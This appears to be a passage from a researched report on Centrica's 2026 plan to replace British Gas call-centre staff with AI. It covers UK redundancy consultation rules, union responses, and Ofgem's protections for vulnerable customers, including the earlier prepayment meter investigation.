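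Because the rule counts redundancies at each site separately, many could fall outside the duty to consult collectively. If Centrica spread 500 redundancies evenly across the six sites linked to the cuts, each would lose about 83 people, which would require 30 days' consultation if Centrica proposed them all at once. But the plan lasts two years, or about eight periods of 90 days. If Centrica also spread the redundancies evenly over time, each site would lose only about ten people per period, and the duty would never arise. Centrica is unlikely to spread them so evenly, but some smaller batches could easily fall below the threshold of 20.

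The Employment Rights Act 2025 is meant to narrow this gap by adding a second threshold that counts redundancies across the whole organisation. In July 2026 this threshold was not yet in force, and the government expected to introduce it in 2027 but was still deciding on the number. NHS Employers' *Our response to the consultation on collective redundancy obligations* (2026) appeared a month before Centrica's announcement. If Centrica spread 500 redundancies evenly, it would make about 60 across the company every 90 days, so the new rule would cover them only if the government set the threshold at 60 or lower.

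### What consultation can change

An employer that recognises a union for the affected staff must consult that union's representatives. GMB's *British Gas* (2025), a page of bulletins for members, lists pay offers and ballots for a "Customer Experience and Sales Collective", so the GMB already has a way to negotiate for customer service staff.

The employer must put certain facts in writing, including its reasons, the number and type of employees it proposes to dismiss, and how it will choose them. For Centrica, this would provide several details missing from its public documents, such as how many jobs it is cutting at each site.

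The talks must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and softening their effects. The employer must enter the talks "with a view to reaching agreement", but it does not have to reach one. It can reject even a good case from the union, as long as it has considered the case properly.

Suppose Centrica proposes to cut 14% of the advisers at a site because contacts have fallen by 20%. The union could ask for the average handling time. If that has risen by 15%, the workload has fallen by only 8%, and the union has a strong argument for saving nearly half of the threatened posts. Arguing against the £500 million savings target would be much harder, because Centrica has already promised it to investors.

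Consultation also has to start while the plan can still change. Centrica's results release calls the role reductions "proposed", but a union could quote O'Brien's remark about "colleagues leaving the group" as evidence that the company had already decided. That remark alone would probably not persuade a tribunal.

### The penalty for failing to consult

If an employer does not consult properly, an employment tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The Employment Rights Act doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay. The new limit applies to dismissals that take effect on or after 6 April 2026, according to Brightmine's *Doubling of collective redundancy protective award*, so it covers redundancies under the plans Centrica announced in June and July. The limit applies in England, Scotland and Wales, according to the UK government's *Your Redundancy Protections*,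 and all six sites are in those countries.

There is no cap on the weekly pay used to calculate the award, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. For an adviser on £520 a week, or about £27,000 a year, the maximum is

180 ÷ 7 × £520 = about £13,400

If Centrica failed to consult 250 such advisers, it could owe them about £3.3 million. Removing their posts would save that much in roughly four months, at the £35,000 to £45,000 a year per post assumed earlier. A company that wanted to cut jobs quickly might accept this cost, though it would also damage relations with the staff it was keeping. Tribunals can award less if an employer made some effort to comply.

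### Whether staff have a say over AI

UK law gives staff no general right to block an AI system at work, so Centrica can put a chatbot in its app without the GMB's agreement. Staff gain a right to collective consultation when the company proposes enough redundancies, but by then the chatbot may have been running for a year.

Some narrower rights apply earlier. Under regulations from 2004, employees of larger companies can request a formal arrangement to be informed and consulted, normally if at least 2% of the workforce makes the request. The arrangement can cover decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised. Employers must also consult union safety representatives about the health and safety effects of new technology. This could help advisers if the chatbot took all the easy questions and left them with angry or distressed callers all day.

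Data protection law is more useful to staff when software makes decisions about them. If Centrica used an AI system to score advisers' calls and pick the lowest scorers for redundancy, the advisers could ask for a person to review the decision. They have no such right over a chatbot that answers a customer's question about a bill.

A union's best opportunity to challenge the cuts probably comes during consultation, when Centrica must give its reasons in writing. The GMB could ask how many customer contacts AI handles now and how many the company expects it to handle next year. It could then propose keeping some posts until the chatbot has been in use for a full winter.

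### Selection, voluntary exit and redeployment

If 300 people at a site do similar work and 40 posts are being cut, the employer has to choose among them fairly. Employers usually score people on skills, performance and disciplinary record.

Using performance scores to choose redundancies is risky in a call centre. One adviser might average nine minutes a call because she mostly answers questions about balances, while a colleague averages 16 because managers send him the accounts of customers who have died. If Centrica scored them on speed, he would lose his job for doing the harder work. Staff with two years' service could challenge such a choice as unfair dismissal, and from January 2027 the Employment Rights Act reduces the required service to six months.

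Asking for volunteers avoids much of this. Voluntary severance suits people who are close to retirement or have another job to go to, and employers often pay extra to attract volunteers. But long-serving staff tend to get the largest payments, so the company may lose the people who are best at the complicated calls the app can't handle.

The employer should also look for other jobs for anyone at risk of redundancy. An employee can try a different job for four weeks without losing the right to redundancy pay if it proves unsuitable. Someone who unreasonably refuses a suitable job can lose the payment, but an adviser could probably refuse a job with much lower pay or a far longer commute and still receive it.

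### Notice and redundancy pay

The legal minimum redundancy payment depends on age, weekly pay and complete years of service, up to 20. Employees need at least two years' service to qualify.

| Age during each year of service | Payment for that year |
|---|---|
| Under 22 | Half a week's pay |
| 22 to 40 | One week's pay |
| 41 or over | One and a half weeks' pay |

Take an adviser aged 46 with 15 years' service who earns £520 a week. She worked ten of those years before turning 41 and five afterwards, so she is due

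(10 × 1 + 5 × 1.5) × £520 = 17.5 × £520 = £9,100

The law caps the weekly pay used in the calculation, but the cap has been at least £700 since 2024 and does not affect her. She also gets a week's notice for each year of service, up to 12 weeks, which is worth another £6,240 whether she works it or is paid instead. If consultation opened on 1 September and lasted 45 days, and she was given notice as soon as it ended, her job would finish on about 8 January.

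A colleague with 18 months' service would get a week's notice and no statutory redundancy pay. Either might receive more, since many large employers pay above the minimum and unions often negotiate redundancy terms. At the statutory rate, Centrica would recover the older adviser's £9,100 in about three months.

### Empty posts and offshore workers

About 800 of the 1,300 posts are outside Centrica's own customer operations, and many of the people affected may work offshore and have none of these rights. Centrica's *Our Modern Slavery Statement 2025* lists 1,810 employees in Group Functions, which include finance, legal and technology. If all 800 posts were there, Centrica would be cutting 44% of its central staff. Even a cut of a quarter would account for only about 450 posts, leaving 350 offshore. This is a rough estimate because some support staff may work in other divisions, but at least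 a few hundred of the cuts are probably offshore.

| | Centrica employee facing redundancy | Post left empty | Offshore worker at a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts towards the threshold of 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Collective consultation | Yes, if the threshold is met | None required | Depends on local law |
| Redundancy pay | Yes, after two years' service | None, because the holder resigned | Depends on local law and the contractor |
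| Main loss | A job | A vacancy, and help for remaining staff | Possibly a job |

Natural attrition is the gentlest method because nobody has to leave. But the remaining advisers may have to cover the work, and the company doesn't have to consult them about it. Each unfilled job is also one fewer opening for someone in Cardiff or Leicester who wanted a first office job.

Offshore workers are in the weakest position. If Centrica stops buying their services, their employer may move them to another client. If the employer has no other work for them, they must rely on their own country's employment law.

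Centrica requires its suppliers to offer fair pay, keep overtime voluntary and provide a safe workplace, and their workers can use its confidential complaints line. Its promise to pay the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, covers only contractors in the UK. In the Home Office's *CENTRICA PLC modern slavery statement summary (2026)*, Centrica said that its policies include freedom of association, but that it did not work with trade unions to monitor conditions. These standards do not oblige Centrica to keep buying the work, or to pay anyone when it stops.

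### What the unions have asked for

The GMB's best-known response to the 2026 cuts is its accusation about chatbots. In the statement CXM quoted, Brumpton-Childs also called the staff "underpaid" but made no specific demand. It is unclear what talks, ballots or agreements have followed since July. Centrica should have held a consultation at any site facing 20 or more redundancies within 90 days. The customer service cuts reported in November, which ПРАЙМ relayed from Sky News, may require a new round.

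Earlier disputes indicate what unions are likely to want. UNISON's *Job losses at British Gas ‘disappointing’* (2019) is the union's response to another plan for 500 redundancies. Matt Lay, its national energy officer, said it would seek no compulsory redundancies, moves to other local sites, training for new roles and a voluntary severance scheme. UNISON was working with the GMB, and complained that some staff had learned of the cuts from the media.

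A promise to avoid compulsory redundancies can lapse. In 2020 UNISON Scotland objected that British Gas's latest plan did not repeat the company's earlier commitments, and warned of a "protracted dispute". The union also said staff were already struggling to give customers a first-rate service. The GMB made a similar complaint in 2026, saying staff were overworked.

When Centrica announced in 2016 that it would close its Oldbury call centre, Unite wanted to keep the site open and planned to use the 45-day consultation to propose alternatives.

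A standing agreement can give a union its main protection before talks on job cuts begin, as it did at Royal Mail. In October 2026 the company announced up to 2,500 job losses in two phases, with managers making up most of the first. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Royal Mail Announcement of Up to 2,500 Job Losses* (2026), a notice from the postal workers' union, told members that Royal Mail had confirmed there would be no compulsory redundancies. The first phase affected about 183 posts in the grades the union represents, and an existing agreement sets out how Royal Mail must redeploy people.

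Centrica could probably make its advisers a similar promise. If it employed 3,000 of them and 10% left each year, replacing nobody would remove 300 posts in the first year and 270 in the second, more than the 500 it wants to cut. But people don't leave in the right places, so Cardiff might lose too many advisers and Leeds too few. Centrica would also have to wait longer for its savings.

If talks fail, a union can ballot for a strike. The Employment Rights Act has simplified the notices required for ballots and strikes, according to Slaughter and May's *Employment Rights Act 2025 Implementation Roadmap*. It also gives workers new protection against dismissal for taking part in industrial action, which began on 18 February 2026, according to the law firm RWK Goodman. But a strike by advisers puts less pressure on a company whose customers can do most things in an app. It would put the most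 pressure on the company in a cold week in January, but would also hurt customers who need to speak to someone.

### Engineers, apprentices and other jobs

Centrica presented the cuts alongside its plans to hire more engineers and take on 500 apprentices in 2026. The number of apprentices happens to match the number of customer operations posts being cut, but Centrica did not offer the apprenticeships to the advisers.

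Some advisers could make the move. They know the customers and the products, and apprenticeships are designed for people without the technical skills. Centrica has also recruited from other careers. BusinessGreen's *Centrica launches 'net zero battalion' after recruiting 500 veterans* (2026) reports that former service personnel now work there in smart energy, engineering and heat pumps. But many of them probably arrived with technical training, which a billing adviser is less likely to have.

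The change would be hard for the 46-year-old adviser. She would probably earn less while training, and would go from working at a desk to driving between homes and working on boilers. If she has a bad back or has to collect a child at three o'clock, the move may be impossible. Because the job is so different, she could reasonably turn it down and keep her redundancy pay.

The number of future engineering jobs is also unclear. O'Shea told investors in July that sales of boiler installations had risen by 11% in the first half and that the company had begun installing air conditioning nationwide, according to Centrica. But he credited "more efficient use of our engineers", and higher productivity lets a company do more work without a proportional increase in staff.

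Jobs closer to her present one would suit her better. O'Shea expects more roles supporting digital platforms, and someone who has explained thousands of bills could check a chatbot's answers or rewrite a confusing help page. Debt collection is another possibility, since O'Brien said the team doing it had "redoubled their efforts". Agreeing repayment plans takes the same patience and knowledge of accounts as dealing with a disputed bill. Centrica has not said how many openings there are in either area, and they may not be in the cities where it is cutting posts.

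Workers who look for similar jobs elsewhere may find other employers cutting back too. Sky put 2,000 contact centre jobs at risk in 2025, according to CXM, and Forrester expects 49% of customer service roles to disappear by 2030.

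## What the cuts mean for vulnerable customers

Most British Gas customers will probably notice little difference when Centrica employs fewer advisers, because the app already does what they need. The cuts matter more to people who can't use the app, can't explain their problem to a machine, or can't wait long for an answer. Ofgem's rules give these customers several kinds of protection, but no clear right to speak to a person. Centrica says they will still reach a person, but has given no figures to support this.

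### Who counts as vulnerable

Ofgem considers customers vulnerable if their circumstances make them significantly less able than a typical customer to protect their interests, or significantly more likely to suffer harm. This can include a woman of 85 with dementia, but also a healthy 40-year-old whose husband has just died. People can also become vulnerable and then stop being vulnerable within a few months.

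Each supplier keeps a Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help because of their age, health, disability or circumstances. Pensioners, disabled people, families with children under five and people who rely on medical equipment can join for free. Customers can ask to join, and suppliers must also look for people who may qualify.

Customers on the register can get bills in large print or braille, have copies sent to a relative, or agree a password that proves a caller at the door is genuine. The supplier also shares their details with the local network company, which can warn them about planned power cuts. Being on the register doesn't lower anyone's bill or cancel a debt.

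About 32% of household electricity customers were on the register at the end of 2025, up from 25% five years earlier, according to Ofgem's progress report *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2026). If British Gas has a typical share, about 2.4 million of its households are on the register.

The register is a poor guide to who will suffer if there are fewer advisers. A parent with a toddler qualifies for it but may be happy using the app, while someone in debt who struggles to read may be missing from it because they have never told British Gas about either problem. Ofgem cites a 2024 survey in which 49% of UK adults had some characteristic of vulnerability. The survey counted adults rather than customers, so its percentage isn't directly comparable with the register's, but the gap is wide. Charities also told Ofgem, which is reviewing the register's purpose, that joining it does not consistently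 lead to timely, practical help.

### What suppliers must provide

Energy suppliers need a licence from Ofgem, and the licence conditions are legally binding. The gas and electricity conditions together fill more than 1,000 pages, according to Ofgem's *Supply licence simplification* (2026). A few of these conditions matter most to vulnerable customers.

| Condition | Subject | What the supplier must do |
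|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standards of conduct | Treat customers fairly, be easy to contact, and take vulnerability into account |
| 26 | Priority Services Register | Find customers who need extra help, and offer it |
| 27 | Difficulty paying | Base repayments on what the customer can afford |
| 27A | Self-disconnection | Look for prepayment customers who run out of credit, and support them |
| 28 | Prepayment meters | Make strict checks before fitting one without consent |
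| 31G | Advice and contact | Run an enquiry service that customers can reach easily |

Ofgem strengthened conditions 27 and 31 in October 2023, according to the consultancy Cornwall Insight's *Ofgem consults on enacting 24/7 meter fault support for consumers* (2024). Suppliers must now prioritise vulnerable customers and offer several ways to get in touch. They must also contact customers who miss two monthly payments in a row, or one quarterly payment, to check whether they are struggling.

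In April 2025 Ofgem added a duty to give customers "appropriate assistance, guidance and advice" at any hour if a faulty meter cuts off their electricity. Running out of credit is not a meter fault, so the duty does not cover customers who can't afford to top up.

None of these conditions appears to give customers an explicit right to a human adviser. The rules come closest in a narrow set of cases, when a supplier wants to fit a prepayment meter without the customer's consent. According to Ofgem, the supplier must first try to contact the customer at least ten times and then send someone to the property for a "site welfare visit".

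The conditions do not appear to set specific rules for AI either. Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025, but this mostly explains how existing duties apply. A supplier can therefore let a chatbot answer first, but the supplier could still break condition 0 if customers who can't use the chatbot have no other practical way to get help. Those customers would then have to complain, which is hard for someone who couldn't reach the supplier.

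### A prepayment customer with no credit

Consider a 70-year-old man in Leicester who lives alone and uses an electric breathing machine at night. He has a prepayment meter, which supplies electricity only while it has credit, and a mobile phone without internet access. On a Friday evening in January, his credit runs out.

When a customer's prepayment meter runs out, they can use a few pounds of emergency credit, and suppliers usually avoid cutting people off overnight or at weekends. If they still haven't topped up by Monday morning, the electricity stops. The industry calls this "self-disconnection", although the customer didn't choose it.

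British Gas told Ofgem that it uses consumption, affordability or smart meter data to spot signs of financial stress and contact customers earlier. Software is better at this than call centre advisers, who could not watch millions of meters. But if a customer has a traditional meter, or a smart meter that has lost its connection, British Gas may not know that anything is wrong until the customer gets in touch.

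In January 2026, 28% of customers who had fallen behind on bills or run out of credit because they couldn't afford to pay had not been in contact with their supplier. The figure was 20% the previous summer and 52% during the energy crisis in spring 2022.

He does ring, and an automated agent asks what the problem is. "My lights have gone off," he says. The agent could easily take this for a local power cut and tell him to call the network company on 105, which would be a reasonable reply to what he said but wouldn't help him.

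The agent might instead understand that the customer is out of credit and explain how to top up, but he has no money until Thursday. If he mentions his breathing machine, the agent should treat the call as urgent, but may just repeat the instructions. Scottish Power trains its staff to listen for signs such as confusion, repeated explanations and background noise. British Gas told Ofgem it was developing real-time alerts and speech analytics to help its staff notice vulnerability during a call.

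These tools could make the remaining advisers better at spotting people who need help. Software that flags the word "oxygen", for example, can catch a mention that a tired adviser might miss. But it can only analyse conversations. If a customer stops ringing and pays through the app, British Gas can't hear that he sounds unwell and has to rely on data about his payments and energy use.

The agent might also fail to pass him to a person. British Gas customers can ask for an adviser during support hours, but he has to know that he can. If he hangs up, the system might record a short call about topping up that needed no further action.

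If he does ask, he joins a queue. Average waits across the industry have fallen to two or three minutes, but Ofgem found that the best suppliers averaged under a minute while some took considerably longer. Waits also vary by time of day, and the Monday after a cold weekend is a bad time to ring. Twenty minutes on hold could use up his phone credit too.

The adviser can lend him additional support credit, an advance for vulnerable customers who can't afford to top up. She should also add him to the register and tell him where to get debt advice. But an advance alone won't keep the electricity on for long. Suppose he tops up by £20 a week, uses £18 of electricity, and the meter takes £5 a week towards an old debt. His money lasts

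(£20 − £5) ÷ £18 × 7 = 5.8 days

and he runs out every week. If the adviser cuts the repayment to £2, it lasts

(£20 − £2) ÷ £18 × 7 = 7 days

A chatbot could do this sum instantly. Finding out that he can't afford £5 is harder, because he may be embarrassed to admit it to anyone. Even with human staff, suppliers often fail to find out what a customer can afford. Ofgem reported that about 58% of customers who were behind on their bills at the end of 2025 had no repayment plan, and called this its central concern about support for people in debt.

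A good written procedure does not guarantee that a vulnerable customer will get help. Ofgem (2026) found that OVO, another large supplier, had suitable internal documents but did not give vulnerable customers who were self-disconnecting the support it owed them. OVO agreed to pay £7 million into a redress fund and provide a further £3.4 million in credit and debt relief (Ofgem, 2026).

### How an average can hide worse service

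The man in Leicester could lose out while British Gas's overall results improve. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a supplier in a week, and 100 of them need a person because of problems like his. The supplier then improves its app and employs fewer advisers.

| Problems solved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 900 customers who can use the app | 720 (80%) | 792 (88%) |
| 100 customers who need a person | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |
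| All 1,000 customers | 790 (79%) | 842 (84%) |

The overall rate rises by five percentage points, while the rate for customers who need help from a person falls by 20 points. Even if the supplier solved none of these customers' problems, the overall rate would be 79.2%, slightly higher than before.

The effect on customers who need a person is easier to see in the average when there are more of them. If they made up 320 of the 1,000 customers, roughly the share on the register, the same changes would lower the overall rate from about 77% to 76%. But many people on the register manage well online. The customers most at risk, those who are offline, in debt and perhaps also ill, are probably a much smaller group.

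There is some evidence of such a gap across the industry. National Energy Action, a fuel poverty charity, accepts in its *Response to Ofgem’s Energy consumer outcomes call for input* that average satisfaction has improved, but says the gains "are not shared equally" and that vulnerable people still have worse outcomes. The National Audit Office, which examines public bodies, also found below-average satisfaction among financially vulnerable customers, according to Ofgem.

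However, vulnerable customers' satisfaction with services from the Priority Services Register rose from 61% in early 2024 to 74% in January 2026. This suggests that people who receive the services think the services have improved, but the figures leave out those who never joined the register.

### Changes to Ofgem's rules

How Ofgem measures service will matter more as it moves to "outcomes-based regulation", which it describes as setting goals and leaving suppliers more freedom in how they reach them. Ofgem plans to start with billing, the most common subject of complaints, by making a good billing outcome a licence condition (*Energy Consumer Outcomes proposed implementation*, 2026).

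Under such a rule, it would matter less whether a person or a chatbot corrected a bill, as long as it was corrected. This could help vulnerable customers, since a supplier couldn't defend itself by pointing to a phone number that nobody answered. Ofgem says it wants a positive result from every customer interaction, which is much more demanding than a good average. But if it mainly checks averages, a supplier could pass while failing the 100 customers in the example.

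Several charities want to keep detailed rules. National Energy Action argues that vulnerable people need clear, enforceable rules because suppliers have far more information and power than their customers. The End Fuel Poverty Coalition objects in *Consumer Outcomes Call for Input and Guaranteed Standards of Performance Review* (2026) that Ofgem has not shown the existing rules hold suppliers back. The debt charity StepChange (2026) says that Ofgem's earlier plans for better debt standards have "faltered", and that Ofgem pursued a voluntary code which never materialised.

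These arguments were about all suppliers and were made before Centrica announced its cuts. The existing protections are still in place. On 30 October 2026 Ofgem decided to remove outdated conditions and tidy up definitions, according to its *Proposed changes to simplify the gas and electricity supply licence*. It had said in June, however, that this exercise was not meant to change what the rules mean.

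### Concerns about the cuts and Centrica's reply

Public criticism of the 1,300 cuts came mainly from the GMB, which focused on its members' jobs. Its claim that staff were already "massively overworked" matters to customers too, because overworked advisers have less time to ask why someone can't pay.

CXM raised the concern most directly, saying the cuts could be daunting for older people, people in financial difficulty and anyone whose problem doesn't fit a chatbot's "decision tree". That phrase describes older chatbots better than the one British Gas uses, but either kind can fail on an unusual problem. IBTimes UK also reported that critics feared vulnerable customers would be left behind.

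On the day of the July announcement, fuel poverty campaigners spoke about Centrica's profits rather than the job cuts. Morning Star's *British Gas owners rake in over £56bn since privatisation 40 years ago* quotes Simon Francis, coordinator of the End Fuel Poverty Coalition, saying the company's recent profits came "on the backs of households struggling in energy debt". Some of his remarks are relevant to vulnerable customers, but they are not evidence that he opposed the job cuts.

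Research for Ofgem (2024) found similar worries about AI in general. Participants feared that it would not fully understand a person's needs, and concerns were stronger among older people. Many also expected AI to make services more efficient.

Centrica says customers who need to speak to a person will still be able to, according to a paraphrase by CXM. A spokesman told STV News that the changes were partly meant to "give our customers the service they want". Neither statement included a waiting time or a number of advisers.

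The promise is plausible, since advisers would have more time for the man in Leicester if easy questions went to the app. But with contact per customer down 20% and the workforce down about 14%, each remaining contact would get only about 7.5% more staff time, or less than a minute on a 12-minute call. If the remaining calls are much harder than the old average, vulnerable customers could wait longer even though fewer people are ringing.

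Centrica could support its promise by publishing how long customers on the register wait for an adviser, including the slowest tenth of calls. It could also report how many people ask the AI for a person but hang up before they reach one. Both figures would be more useful than an average for all customers, and the company's phone system probably records most of the data needed.

### Ratings and complaints

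Centrica (2026) told investors that British Gas had an "Excellent" score of 4.4 out of 5 on the review site Trustpilot, up from 4.3 a year earlier. It also reported fewer complaints per customer across its Retail division. Both are good signs, but neither is a good measure of how well British Gas serves people who can't use the app.

Trustpilot reviewers choose to post and need internet access, so the man in Leicester could not easily leave a review. A reviewer may also be praising an engineer who mended a boiler, which has little to do with the call centre. The rise from 4.3 to 4.4 is also small, particularly given rounding.

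Centrica did not say how far complaints had fallen, and its claim covers all of Retail, not just British Gas households. Complaints can fall because service has improved or because complaining has become harder. Under the industry's rules, an expression of dissatisfaction that calls for a response counts as a complaint, even if the customer doesn't use that word. A chatbot therefore has to recognise that "this is the third time I've asked" may be a complaint.

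Independent evidence about British Gas is less favourable, notably its Citizens Advice score of 2.0 out of 5 for billing and metering. But that score covers April to June 2026, before Centrica confirmed most of the cuts, so it is a baseline for judging their effect.

Ofgem's surveys show that the industry is improving on average. Overall satisfaction with customer service reached a record 77% in January 2026, according to the UK government's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market*. Ofgem reported that 78% were satisfied with how easy it was to contact their supplier. But satisfaction with how easy bills are to understand fell from 85% to 82% in about six months. These figures cover all suppliers and predate the cuts.

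Customers who can't settle a complaint with their supplier can take it to the Energy Ombudsman, an independent body that can order the supplier to put things right. The government plans to have customers' details sent to the Ombudsman automatically when a dispute reaches deadlock. This should help people who would otherwise give up, but it will also make the Ombudsman's figures harder to interpret, because cases against British Gas could rise even if its service stayed the same.

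The winter of 2026–27 will be a better test than any of these figures, but an incomplete one, because Centrica is spreading the cuts over two years. All suppliers get more calls in cold weather, so the fairest comparison will be with the previous winter and with rivals' performance in the same months.

### The prepayment meter case

Centrica is asking the public to trust it with vulnerable customers soon after admitting that British Gas badly failed some of them. On 15 May 2026, a month before the first job cuts, Ofgem closed a three-year investigation into how British Gas fitted prepayment meters without customers' consent.

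Suppliers use prepayment meters to recover debt and stop it growing. With a court warrant, they can enter a home and fit one even if the customer refuses. Someone who was behind on bills can then lose heating when the money runs out. In January 2023 Citizens Advice reported that a third of people on prepayment meters had disconnected at least once in the past year because they couldn't afford to top up. Of those who had disconnected, 19% had gone more than 24 hours without supply at least once.

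Ofgem opened its investigation on 2 February 2023, and British Gas stopped fitting meters under warrant at about the same time. That May, Ofgem widened the inquiry to include the rules on the Priority Services Register and self-disconnection. It eventually examined five years of the company's conduct.

Ofgem concluded that British Gas had broken licence conditions that protect vulnerable customers and had inappropriately fitted meters in some homes. Managers had received warnings about some of the underlying failings from an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021. They acted both times, but Ofgem found that their response was inadequate and the improvements did not last. British Gas took adequate action only after the investigation began.

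The company agreed to pay £20 million into Ofgem's Voluntary Redress Fund, which supports charities that help energy customers. It will also write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt and compensate people affected between 2018 and 2021. It has already paid some of those affected later. Alliance News' *Centrica's British Gas owes GBP20 million in redress after Ofgem probe* (2026) counts the compensation as part of the £20 million, but Ofgem lists the two separately.

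Eastern Eye puts the total at up to £112 million and calls it compensation for customers. This appears to be the sum of the £20 million, the £70 million and a £22.4 million support package that British Gas launched in 2023. Much of the money is debt relief or funding for charities, and British Gas had already spent part of the support package before the settlement.

"What happened should never have happened, and I am sorry," O'Shea said, according to Alliance News. In a statement carried in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation*, Centrica admits errors in identifying vulnerable customers whom it should have excluded.

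The case is not evidence against AI, because the conduct Ofgem examined ended in February 2023, before British Gas had its current chatbot, and Ofgem did not blame automation in its published findings. People worked on these cases and still failed to protect vulnerable customers, so keeping every adviser would not by itself prevent similar failures.

The public has reason to want more than Centrica's assurance that people will reach an adviser. British Gas had rules for protecting vulnerable customers and twice learned that it was not following them properly, yet the problems continued for years. An automated phone line must also start by recognising who is vulnerable, which is the step that went wrong then.

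British Gas says it has since improved its data, checks and the way it escalates difficult cases. It must get independent assurance that the changes work, and it is setting up a panel to advise on vulnerable customers in debt. Citizens Advice said the settlement showed that such behaviour has "serious consequences". Eight other suppliers paid a combined £73.6 million after a separate Ofgem review of meters fitted in 2022 and 2023.
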